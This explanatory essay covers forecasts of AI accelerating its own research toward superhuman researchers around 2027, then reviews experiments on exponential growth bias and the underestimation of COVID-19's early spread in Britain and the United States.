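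If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress comes from better software and more computing power for training, and that AI's help with research mainly speeds up the software improvements. If software had supplied half of the earlier progress, it would now have to improve three times as fast for the total to double, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If it had supplied two-thirds, it would have to improve two and a half times as fast.

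Software improvements in turn require both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, in the form

pace of software progress ∝ √(labor × experimental computing power)

When experimental computing power stays on its old trend, tripling the pace of progress takes nine times as much effective labor. Cotra gets a range of four to nine times after allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speedup. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the present requirement at perhaps ten times. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about twelve times as fast.

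A tenfold speedup is closer to giving every researcher ten days to work for each calendar day than to hiring ten times the staff, because large teams have to coordinate. If each speedup helps produce the next, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra presents this as an extrapolation, not as a median estimate.

### From a doubled pace to 2027

Lifland and colleagues interpreted METR's findings to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That fits the benchmark result, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by November. They then estimated when the SAR would arrive in several ways:

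| Method | Arrival of the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste as a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic employees' self-reported speedup exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each point on the capability index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
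| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | sometime in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of the extrapolations leave out further acceleration from automation, so Lifland and colleagues consider them conservative in that respect. They think the employees' reports may be too optimistic, but that an exponential curve may rise too slowly to extrapolate those reports accurately.

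The February 2027 date deserves the most caution because it comes from the small, unusual set of simulations in which AI had already sped up research far more than the forecasters expected. Those simulations may have the right combination of inputs. But such a large surprise could also mean that the model is missing something, and selecting the simulations that match one observation would not fix that. The predicted date is later if the simulations must also match a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026. The forecasters explored several explanations for the model's error but did not reach a strong conclusion.

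The methods also share much of their evidence. Anthropic supplied the employee surveys, the automation levels and the internal benchmark scores, so the six dates in the table are not fully independent evidence that the SAR will arrive in 2027.

The forecasters gave chances between 35% and 65% that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. These figures, like the SAR date, assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. That assumption may not hold, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down on September 12, while METR was still working at the company. The forecasters themselves argue for a pause or a deliberate reduction in pace, which would make their date wrong.

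### How much of the speedup is AI's work?

Karthik Tadepalli published an explainer that largely agreed with METR, but later had doubts. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR ruled out faster growth in training computation but not in the computing power that Anthropic uses for experiments. A company whose researchers suddenly get more done has good reason to give them more computing power. In a model built by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling experimental computing power relative to its trend speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24, even if AI helps no more than before.

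AI would still be part of the explanation, because dividing 1.9 by 1.24 leaves a speedup of about 1.5. But the difference matters for forecasts, because a company can give researchers extra machines only as long as it can buy them or take them from other uses. A speedup that depends on extra machines may not compound the way AI's own contribution could.

The other main claim Tadepalli disputes is that AI makes researchers many times faster. Tadepalli had earlier used a sevenfold speedup to explain METR's result. Making everyone seven times as fast is worth much more than having seven times the staff, because people working in parallel get in each other's way. Tadepalli's figures are consistent with squaring the speedup, which makes it equivalent to 49 times the staff. If so, Anthropic should prefer losing 48 of every 49 researchers, about 98%, to giving up its best AI models. Tadepalli doubts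 that its researchers would agree.

OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's headcount or computing power they would give up to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. The median answer was 40% of headcount or 30% of computing power. A full team is 1.67 times as large as one that has lost 40% of its people. The square root of 1.67 is about 1.3, so the newest models make these researchers only about 1.3 times as fast, which in the model speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.10 to 1.12. Tadepalli suspects the true effect is higher, but not by much.

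The comparison is less damaging to METR's estimate than it looks, because the answers come from another company and measure the gain over GPT-5.2 rather than over no AI. But GPT-5.2 came out two months after METR's baseline period ended, so it is a reasonable starting point for judging the acceleration since then. People may also not know how much a tool helps them. They could exaggerate when asked for a multiple, as Tadepalli suggests, because "12 times as productive" comes to mind more easily than "1,100% more productive". They could also underestimate how badly they would cope without the tool.

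If experimental computing power contributed a factor of 1.24 and AI labor a factor of 1.12, their product is about 1.4. That is well short of METR's main estimate, but it happens to match the figure METR gets when it includes every company's models. Much of the argument about 2027 could therefore depend on which set of models is the better measure of progress.

Google DeepMind's recovery is also some evidence against the idea that AI assistance now decides who leads. In the spring of 2026 its public models were far behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Tadepalli no longer considered the company a contender because the others had better internal models to help them. By November its new Gemini models scored very well on benchmarks, although its own figures on research automation were closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic. Tadepalli accepts that DeepMind's internal models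 may still lag, but if AI were already helping the leaders extend their lead, the gap between public models should be growing.

### Other people's odds

Mowshowitz gives the SAR slightly less than an even chance of arriving in 2027, and would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. These odds are much closer to the AI Futures Project's than the reactions to METR's report might suggest. Mowshowitz thinks dismissing superintelligence in 2027 would be a clear mistake, but also worries that some people have started to treat it as the default.

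The report itself had little effect on Mowshowitz. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, while Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz thinks people who changed their forecasts sharply in November had not taken the companies' earlier statements seriously. Tadepalli sees the opposite problem, that people revise their dates eagerly when news suggests faster progress but much less when it suggests slower progress.

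The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is at the early end of the range of forecasts. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had long argued that current models' inability to learn as people do would limit their usefulness. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

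Patel's evidence included METR's estimate and Anthropic's report that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. But progress in mathematics influenced Patel most. In 2024 models could barely solve problems from a high school competition, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in the field, in 88 hours. Patel concedes that models are better at settling well-defined questions than at asking deep ones. That is a serious limitation in mathematics, where much of the point is to find new concepts. But AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes a model train more efficiently or perform better, and they can often find out through patient trial and error.

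In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, gave a 10% to 20% chance that automated research would produce a rapid leap to superhuman AI in the next three years. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Both thought even Erdil's figure was high enough that society needs a plan. Erdil's median is 2040, but Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game sold on Steam, the online video game store, and robots will be able to fold laundry at about human speed.

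### From AI research to everything else

These forecasters differ most in what they expect to happen after AI takes over AI research. The AI Futures Project treats the step from the SAR to TED-AI as more research, which the SAR would do quickly. Someone who gives the SAR a 65% chance of arriving in 2027 and TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 must think that, if the SAR arrives in 2027, TED-AI has about a 77% chance of following by the end of that year. Someone who thinks the step would take ten years can accept the 65% and still expect AGI in the late 2030s.

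Erdil says he and Kokotajlo differ mainly in how likely they think a software-only singularity is. In this scenario, AIs keep finding better ways to use a fixed stock of computing power and roughly fixed outside data. Each improvement helps them find the next, and the process runs long enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil doesn't rule this out, but says the evidence so far doesn't justify high confidence in it.

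Tadepalli adds that METR's findings should not change anyone's mind on this point, because METR studied progress toward automating AI research, not what would follow from it. Someone who expects AI to get stuck for lack of data from other fields could accept every number in the report and still expect that. Running a hospital department or negotiating a contract involves knowledge that people rarely write down, and it can take months to find out whether a decision was good. An AI researcher cannot collect that experience by running more experiments in a data center.

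Kokotajlo replies that today's models need so much data because they learn inefficiently, which is itself a problem for AI research to solve. Once research speeds up, he expects it to overcome such limitations fairly quickly, producing AIs that can learn a new job from limited experience, as people do. If so, nobody would have to gather data from every occupation beforehand.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, makes a related argument from the history of the field. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, but it also worked for general text and images. They developed reasoning models on mathematics and simple code, and those models became useful elsewhere. Patel also cites a study with the Princeton student Jerry Han, which found that better data explained more of the progress in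 pretraining since 2019 than better architectures did. The data had improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text, which is work for machine learning researchers rather than experts in other fields.

That study supports Patel on pretraining, but the objection is strongest for the later stages of training, where models practice particular kinds of work and something has to judge the results. Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, argued that turning vague goals into measures a model can't game is most of the work of building AGI. Patel replies that researchers can measure general ability without a test for every profession. They could see how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on texts written before 1700 could work out general relativity. A model that did well on both would clearly be learning in a more general way, though researchers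 would still be guessing about whether it would make a good manager.

Patel imagines AI researchers fitting the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6, about six years' worth, into a single year. That progress also relied on huge increases in computing power. Suppose better algorithms supplied 46% of it, the share that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses for time horizons, and that computing power keeps growing at its usual rate. Software would then have to improve about twelve times as fast as usual. By the square-root rule that Cotra uses, that takes roughly 140 times as much effective research labor, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. A company with a SAR could run many copies of it at high speed, so that much labor isn't an absurd assumption. But 140 is more than ten times the speedup that Anthropic's staff report today, and they may be exaggerating.

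## Why people underestimate exponential growth

When psychologists ask people to continue an exponential trend by intuition, most guess too low, often by a factor of ten or more. This tendency is called exponential growth bias, and researchers have studied it since the 1970s with questions about pollution, savings, pond weed and disease.

### The early experiments

In 1975, the Dutch psychologist Willem Wagenaar and a colleague, Sagaria, published what seems to be the first experiment on the bias. In such studies, subjects see a few values of a growing quantity and estimate a later one. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) gives the example of an index that stands at 3 in 1971, then at 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the next four years. Each value is roughly 2.7 times the one before, so the best prediction for 1980 is 22,026.

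*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) describes a pattern in the guesses from Wagenaar's experiments. People behaved as if they correctly multiplied by the same factor at each step, but their factor was much too small. Where the true factor was e^b, theirs was close to e^(βb), with β typically below 0.2. With a β of 0.2, someone starting from 148 in 1975 would predict only about 400 for 1980. Even a straight line that adds the last increase of 93 each year would reach 613.

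In the 1978 paper, showing people more values did not help. Replacing the numbers with duckweed spreading across a pond did not help either. Timmers and Wagenaar had more success with series that fall, such as square miles per person instead of people per square mile. When reversed, the index in the example starts at 22,026, drops to 403 by 1975 and should reach 3 in 1980, which is much easier to believe.

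The usual definition of the bias, from the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman, who studied its effect on household finances, is "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively" (quoted in Berg, Lungu and colleagues, 2022, *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*). To linearize a curve is to treat it as a straight line. This describes many people in later studies well, but it doesn't quite match Wagenaar's subjects, who seemed to use a curve that was too flat.

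### A scale from a straight line to the correct curve

Suppose a town has 100 cases of a disease and the number doubles every three days. After 15 days it has doubled five times, to 200, 400, 800, 1,600 and then 3,200. Someone who sees 100 new cases in the first three days and assumes the same increase every three days would expect 600. That forecast matches the actual number after three days and is still fairly close after six, at 300 compared with 400.

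Most people's answers fall somewhere between these extremes, and the economists Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff built a model that places each person on a scale between them. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, write the model as:

believed value = α × κ(1 + ρ)^t + (1 − α) × κ(1 + ρt)

Here κ is the starting value, ρ is the growth rate per period and t is the number of periods. The first part is the correct exponential and the second is a straight line. A person with an α of 1 perceives the growth correctly, and one with an α of 0 ignores compounding altogether. In the example, κ is 100, ρ is 1 (a doubling is growth of 100%) and t is 5. A resident who expects 1,250 cases has an α of 0.25, because 0.25 × 3,200 + 0.75 × 600 = 1,250.

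Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption*, measured the bias in a representative sample of Americans and paid them based on their answers. They classified about a third of the subjects as fully biased (α = 0). More biased people had built up fewer assets. In their model, this could happen because people who ignore compounding underestimate how fast both savings and debts grow. But the correlation doesn't prove that the bias makes people poorer, because a weak education, for example, could cause both.

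Stango and Zinman's version is closer to Wagenaar's. People use an exponential curve, but with the exponent multiplied by some β below 1:

believed value = κ(1 + ρ)^(βt)

The resident who expects 600 cases has a β of about 0.52, as if only 2.6 of the five doublings would happen. Both formulas describe people's answers, not how they reach them. The Levy–Tasoff model also depends on the length of a period. Doubling every three days is the same as growing by 26% a day, but a person who ignores compounding will predict 600 cases after 15 days when given the first description and 490 when given the second, because they add 26 cases each day.

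### Reconstructing the case counts of March 2020

The pandemic let psychologists study how people perceive a real, widely reported exponential trend. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments run in the second half of March 2020, when American case numbers were doubling about every three days. The participants were Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

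In the first experiment, participants estimated the total number of American cases on each day from March 17 to March 21. Their average estimates rose in almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth over the whole period by 45.7%. Conservatives' estimates rose less steeply than liberals' did. Their estimates for the first three days were also higher than liberals', so they were not simply playing down the disease.

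This experiment is weaker evidence of a faulty intuition about growth than it first appears. Participants estimated numbers that had already been in the news, so they could have been wrong just because they hadn't followed it. People who are unsure of a set of numbers also tend to guess too close to the middle, overestimating low values and underestimating high ones. This would flatten any rising trend, including a linear one.

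In the second experiment, Lammers and colleagues gave half the participants a short warning before they estimated the cases from March 17 to March 23. It said that many people wrongly imagine a steady increase, and that the number of patients was doubling every three days. The estimates of those who read it curved upward more than the other group's, though they still underestimated the growth, and they supported social distancing more. Because the warning included the doubling time as well as the caution about intuition, we can't tell from the experiment which of the two helped.

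The third experiment avoided that problem. Everyone learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then predicted the number of cases 15 days later. Half gave only the final figure. The others first estimated cases after 3, 6, 9 and 12 days, and their final estimates were 173% higher on average, or about 2.7 times as high. They also supported social distancing and a lockdown more. Both groups had the same facts, so working through the steps must have made the difference. People who knew the doubling time did not apply it repeatedly unless prompted.

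Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated this experiment in November 2020 with 124 politics students in Germany. They expected a smaller bias, because most of the students had recently studied mathematics at school and had heard politicians talk about exponential growth for months. The students learned that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on March 22 and 50,000 on March 25, and estimated the number for April 9. At that rate, infections would double five more times, to 1.6 million. Students who received step-by-step help gave estimates 142% higher than the others, nearly as large a gap as the American one.

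This comparison is harder to interpret than the original because only the students who got help were told to keep doubling. The rest saw two numbers, which fit a straight line as well as an exponential, so some may have assumed a different kind of growth. Jäckle and Ettensperger acknowledge that the hint may explain part of the difference, but they think nearly every student already knew that the virus spread exponentially.

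Some of the American estimates were unrealistically high from the first intermediate step, and Jäckle and Ettensperger suspect that 10–15% of the participants had not read the questions properly or had answered at random. Such answers raise the average, so they could distort the 173% figure. The German students' answers did not show this pattern, and the intermediate steps still made a large difference to their estimates.

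The effect on opinions was more limited. The German students who received help rated contact restrictions about 0.8 points higher on a 10-point scale, but the help had no significant effect on their approval of masks, restaurant closures or part-time remote schooling.

### Doubling times and dates

How growth is described can matter as much as how well people understand it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) asked 459 students at Swiss universities about a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease. They told some students that cases were growing by 26% a day and others that cases were doubling every three days, which is nearly the same rate. Measures such as social distancing would slow the growth to 9% a day, or one doubling every eight days. The students answered on March 25 and 26, 2020, and had agreed not to use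 calculators.

Two of the groups estimated how many cases there would be after 30 days at each speed, and how many cases the measures would prevent:

| Question | Growth described as | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who guessed too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases at the slow rate | 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Cases at the slow rate | doubling every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
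| Cases at the fast rate | 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Cases at the fast rate | doubling every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |
| Cases prevented | 26% cut to 9% | 986,330 | 8,600 | 94% |
| Cases prevented | 3 days lengthened to 8 | 984,271 | 82,000 | 87% |

At the fast rate, 26% a day, growth produces ten doublings in 30 days. The median student who heard the percentage allowed for about four doublings, and the median student who heard the doubling time allowed for about eight. People can double a number repeatedly in their heads, but few can work out the effect of 26% daily growth over 30 days. Schonger and Sele recommend using the rule of 72 to convert a percentage into a doubling time. Dividing 72 by the growth rate in percent gives the approximate doubling time, so 9% a day means doubling about every eight days.

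The size of the bias varies from one question to the next. People underestimated growth more when it was faster, even on scales that are supposed to allow for the speed. Among students who heard percentages, the median answers imply a β of about 0.63 at the slow rate and 0.39 at the fast rate. In the Levy–Tasoff model, α drops from about 0.15 to less than 0.01.

The other two groups answered the same questions in terms of time, estimating how long it would take to reach a million cases and how much longer it would take with the measures in place. The correct answer for the delay was about 50 days. Students who heard percentages gave a median answer of 60 days, and only 44% of them underestimated the delay. Those who heard doubling times gave a median of exactly 50 days, and only 36% underestimated it.

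Part of the improvement comes from the arithmetic. Going from 974 cases to a million takes ten doublings, which is 10 × 3 = 30 days without the measures and 10 × 8 = 80 days with them. Someone who miscounts by one doubling gets the number of cases wrong by a factor of two, but the date wrong by only three or eight days. But this can't explain all of the improvement. If students had assumed the slow growth implied by the median guess of 15,000 cases, they would have expected a million cases after about 76 days. The median answer was 30 days, which is correct.

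Asking about time removed the tendency to err in one direction, but individual students could still be far off, since a median can be correct even when most answers are not. Schonger and Sele counted a student as biased only for underestimating the growth or the benefit, so someone who wildly overestimated the days gained did not count as biased.

The students had particular trouble judging the effect of a change in the growth rate. Each student estimated the number of cases under fast growth, the number under slow growth, and the number prevented by slowing the growth, which should equal the difference between the first two. When the question about prevention came first, students' answers averaged roughly 37% of the difference between their own two estimates if they had heard growth described in percentages, and 14% if they had heard doubling times. When it came last, the averages were 69%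 and 81%. So people underestimate the effect of slowing exponential growth by more than their errors about the growth itself would suggest, unless they have just thought about both outcomes.

### Straight lines on a logarithmic graph

On a linear graph, each step up the axis adds the same amount, and an exponential curve looks almost flat before it rises steeply. On a logarithmic graph, each step multiplies the value by the same number, as in 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. On this graph, steady exponential growth is a straight line, which people can extend by eye.

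*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021) describes an April 2020 test of whether this helps. In it, 122 volunteers saw graphs of the first 20 days of five invented epidemics and estimated the number of cases on day 30. Each epidemic appeared on both kinds of scale, and with a vertical axis that ended at either 1,000 or 10,000. The longer axis imitated a graph that also has to fit a country with a much worse outbreak.

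Estimates were worst on linear graphs with the longer axis, where the early growth looked small. Axis length made no difference on logarithmic graphs. For the slowest of the five epidemics, which grew by an average of 31% a day, estimates from logarithmic graphs were close to correct. Their advantage over linear graphs shrank as growth got faster. For the three fastest epidemics, linear graphs with the shorter axis did about as well as logarithmic ones in most comparisons, and people underestimated the growth on all the graphs.

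The near-perfect estimates at 31% don't prove that a logarithmic graph lets people see growth accurately, because two errors may have partly canceled out. Hutzler and colleagues made the growth rates fall over time, as happened in the real epidemic, so extending the early growth perfectly would have given too high an estimate. People usually underestimate how fast growth will continue, which would have brought their estimates closer to the right answer.

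Other researchers had found that logarithmic graphs confuse people. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, suggested that both results were right, because the studies had set different tasks. They gave 95 students in Lithuania a graph of invented case numbers for three countries, with either a linear or a logarithmic scale. When the students read a value off the graph, 86% were right with the linear scale and 42% with the logarithmic one. Many of those who misread the logarithmic scale took a point halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000 to mean about 500, when it meant about 300. But when the students judged which of two countries a third would come to resemble, 96% were right with the logarithmic scale and 60% with the linear one.

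When the students predicted an actual number of future cases, those who saw the linear graph guessed too low and those who saw the logarithmic graph guessed too high. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues consider overestimation the safer mistake in an epidemic, but they point out that someone could choose a scale to make a trend look more or less alarming.

### Knowing about the bias

Most of the Swiss students knew that people underestimate exponential growth. After the students had answered, Schonger and Sele showed them the fast-growth question again and asked how the others had probably done. Among those who had estimated case numbers, 83% of the students given percentages and 91% of those given doubling times thought most of the others had guessed too low. But 90% of the first group and 67% of the second had guessed too low themselves, so at least 73% of the first group both expected the error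 in others and made it.

Schonger and Sele compare this bias to an optical illusion, which doesn't go away when someone explains it. To correct for the bias, people have to know how large their error is. The students who guessed 15,000 would have had to multiply their guess by 67, and doubling it would still have left them far too low.

Mathematical training doesn't reliably prevent the error either. In Melnik-Leroy and colleagues' experiment, half the students studied computer science and half studied foreign languages, and at first the two groups did not differ significantly on any question. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Of the two earlier studies that Melnik-Leroy and colleagues cite, Wagenaar and Sagaria's found that mathematical sophistication made no difference, while a more recent one found that people who knew more mathematics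 underestimated less. Both relied on people's own accounts of their mathematical background.

Training seemed to help the students. After two slides that explained the graph, the share of computer scientists who could read a value off the logarithmic scale rose from 35% to 89%, while the share of language students rose only from 50% to 58%. On the linear graph, where the correct prediction was 640 cases, the computer scientists' average guess rose from 414 to 615 and the language students' from 282 to 406. No group answered twice without seeing the slides, so some of the gain may have come from answering the same questions a second time.

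Other attempts at teaching have had mixed results. A simple graphical lesson did not help Levy and Tasoff's subjects. Lammers and colleagues think their own short instructions may have worked because the virus was frightening and constantly in the news. They also cite evidence from Israel's extreme inflation in the early 1980s that living through exponential growth makes people more receptive to help with it.

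People who trust their intuition have little reason to look for help. The computer scientists in Lithuania did no better than the language students, but they were more confident in their first answers and found the questions easier. According to Lammers and colleagues, earlier research had found that the people who knew least about exponential growth, and always extended it in a straight line, were especially confident.

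Cordes, Foltice and Langer, in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, distinguish arithmetic errors from conceptual ones. A calculator would fix the arithmetic errors but not the conceptual ones, because someone who doesn't realize that growth compounds would enter the wrong calculation. Jäckle and Ettensperger conclude from this line of research that people tend to blame poor mental arithmetic for mistakes that are actually conceptual. The step-by-step experiments fit that view only partly, because people who could double a number five times did much better once someone told them to.

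### How much of the evidence holds up

In the early experiments, subjects had to work out the rule of growth for themselves, which is an obvious weakness. In the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, rounding makes the ratio between neighboring values vary from 2.3 to 2.9. Five more years of growth from 148 gives about 10,000 at the lower ratio and about 28,000 at the higher one.

A guess of 400 is still much too low. But growth that is exponential across five numbers may not stay exponential. If the numbers describe pollution, a subject may reasonably expect a government to step in, and so give a low answer despite understanding exponential growth. Psychologists have also argued that the early data could not show whether people extrapolate with an exponential whose exponent is too small or with some other curve, such as a polynomial.

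Later experiments avoid much of this by stating the growth rate, so participants don't have to infer a rule and there is a single correct answer. Nine in ten of the Swiss students who were told that cases would grow by 26% a day still guessed too low. Levy and Tasoff found the bias in a representative sample, not just among students. Teichman and Zamir (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, cite experiments and observational studies from many settings and populations. The general finding therefore doesn't depend on the early experiments.

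The size and consequences of exponential growth bias are less certain. The Swiss students who heard that cases doubled every eight days showed no overall tendency to guess too low, so people do not underestimate every exponential. Little research covers some of the settings where the bias might matter most. Berg and colleagues searched for studies of how people perceive the exponential growth of infectious diseases and found only about a dozen that qualified, with methods too different to combine the results into one estimate. Most of these studies recorded what people said about an epidemic rather than how they behaved in one.

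### Growth rates that are unknown or changing

In most of these experiments, people either learned the growth rate or saw a smooth series from which they could calculate it. Outside the laboratory, they often have to estimate it from a few unreliable measurements, and uncertainty about the rate can make their forecasts too low on average even when their arithmetic is correct. Suppose the town's 100 cases are equally likely to double every three days or every six. After 30 days there will be either 102,400 cases or 3,200, an average of 52,800. Someone who assumes a doubling time of four and a half days, midway between the two, will expect only about 10,000. Compounding turns modest uncertainty about growth into a lopsided range of outcomes, and economists who study investors have found a related error, which they call skewness neglect.

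The growth rate may also change. Hutzler and colleagues included falling rates, but the rates fell smoothly and by similar amounts in every graph. Schonger and Sele told students about a change and gave them both rates. Neither experiment tested whether people notice when a doubling time starts to shorten or lengthen, or how soon they should trust signs of such a change.

Schonger and Sele also point out that most real exponential processes eventually meet a limit, so a logistic curve may describe them better in the long run. Low guesses can then be more accurate. If the 100 cases are in a school of 1,000 pupils, and the spread slows as fewer pupils remain to be infected, a logistic curve gives about 780 cases after 15 days. The straight-line forecast of 600 is fairly close, while the exponential forecast of 3,200 is more than three times the size of the school. Most of the experiments would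 still count 600 as biased, because they test whether people can project exponential growth, not whether they can recognise when it will slow.

People who forecast for a living can also use a calculator, see how their earlier forecasts turned out, and argue with colleagues. Nearly all the subjects in these experiments had only minutes to answer, with no tools or feedback. A professional who puts a doubling time into a spreadsheet will not make the Swiss students' mistake, but still has to choose the doubling time and decide how long it will hold.

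## How the spread of COVID-19 was misjudged in early 2020

In March 2020, the scientists advising the British government knew that COVID-19 was spreading exponentially, but they thought cases were doubling every five to six days, when the real figure was about three. Many other people also expected too few cases, though not always because they misunderstood exponential growth. Some forecasters instead predicted far more patients and deaths than there were.

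### From the first reports to lockdown

Most of the dates below come from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* and from *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021).

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 23–24 | China locks down Hubei, the province where the outbreak began |
| January 30 | The World Health Organization (WHO) declares an international emergency |
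| February 22–23 | Italy locks down some northern towns |
| March 9 | Italy locks down nationally, with 7,375 confirmed cases and 366 deaths |
| March 11 | The WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic |
| March 13 | The UK tells people with symptoms to stay at home, and tests them only if they need a hospital |
| March 16 | The UK advises everyone to keep their distance from others |
| March 20 | The UK closes pubs and restaurants |
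| March 23 | The UK announces a national lockdown |

Hallett, the Inquiry's chair, called February "a lost month" in the *Module 2 Report*. Ministers knew of a worst case in which up to 80% of the population would catch the virus. The BBC's *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told* reports that Graham Medley, a modeler who advised the government, testified that it was clear in February that the health service was going to be overwhelmed. But the government could not tell how soon this would happen just from knowing how bad the epidemic could get.

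On March 18, the chief medical officer sent the prime minister a paper estimating that London's 800 intensive care beds would be full in 15 days if the new restrictions had no effect (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023). Patients already occupied more than 100 of the beds, so three doublings would fill them all. That would take 15 days if the number of patients doubled every five days, but only nine if it doubled every three.

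Two days later, Pellis and colleagues showed the government's modeling group that confirmed cases were doubling about every three days in the UK and other European countries. More testing could have inflated the case counts, so they also checked Italian hospital and intensive care admissions, which were doubling every two to three days. A team at Public Health England had independently reached the same figure for England, and the advisers quickly revised their own estimate.

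### The cost of a week

If infections double every three days, one week multiplies them by 2^(7/3), or about five. The advisers' slower rate gives much smaller numbers:

| Wait | Growth if doubling every 3 days | Growth if doubling every 5.5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 5-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 9 days | 8-fold | 3.1-fold |
| 3 weeks | 128-fold | 14-fold |

The nine-day row matters because Pellis and colleagues found that a new restriction usually took at least that long to affect the case count. People infected just before a restriction began took time to develop symptoms, get worse and reach a hospital. A government that waited to see whether one measure had worked before trying the next could face eight times as many cases by the time it found out. Adding beds helped little, since doubling a country's hospital capacity would delay the point at which hospitals filled by only three days.

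India locked down on March 24 with 434 confirmed cases and no deaths. Italy had 17 times as many cases when it locked down, a difference of about four doublings, or 12 days. Both countries missed many infections, so the comparison is rough.

Hallett concluded that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* criticized the Inquiry's statement that modeling "has established" this figure. Connah replied for the Inquiry in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, noting that the regulator objected to the degree of certainty and was not questioning the Inquiry's conclusions.

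The modeled fall in deaths is smaller than the 80% or so that one might expect from a fivefold difference in infections, probably because infections were already growing more slowly in the week before the lockdown. UK case counts dropped below their exponential trend about nine days after March 13, which suggests that people had begun to infect fewer others by mid-March.

### What American modelers forecast

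For *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich (2022) ran 13 weekly surveys from February 18 to May 11, 2020, each answered by 15 to 22 experts in modeling infectious disease. They averaged the experts' probabilities to get a group forecast, as AI Impacts does with AI researchers.

At the start of each week, the experts forecast how many confirmed cases the United States would have by the end of it. In the first four surveys, the group's median was on average 51% too low. If cases were doubling every three days, someone who expected them to double every five and a half would make a similar error, with a forecast 47% too low after six days. Wider testing may also have raised the count in ways the experts could not foresee.

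In the next nine surveys the average error was only 2.5%, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) examines the fifth survey, from March 16–17. The group gave an 80% chance that the count on March 22 would be between 7,061 and 24,180, but it was 33,404. For March 29, their 80% range was 10,500 to 81,500, and the count was 139,061. That exceeded the highest figure 15 of the 18 experts had considered plausible.

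The group's wider 90% ranges did better, containing the true count in all 13 of the end-of-week forecasts. McAndrew and Reich think this may mean the ranges were too wide. But 13 independent ranges that each had a 90% chance of containing the true count would all do so about a quarter of the time, so the result is weak evidence that they were too wide. Individual experts were less reliable than the group. In each of the first five surveys, the typical expert's case forecast scored worse than a benchmark that spread probability evenly between the lowest and highest figures any expert had given.

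The experts also forecast American deaths by the end of 2020. Across five surveys, the group's median ranged from 150,000 to a little over 250,000. McAndrew and Reich used 336,802 as the actual count, so the medians were again too low, though all five of the group's ranges included it. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, the group gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths. A computer model the federal government was using in late March predicted 81,000 deaths, with the outbreak over by early August.

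### What experts and the public expected in Britain

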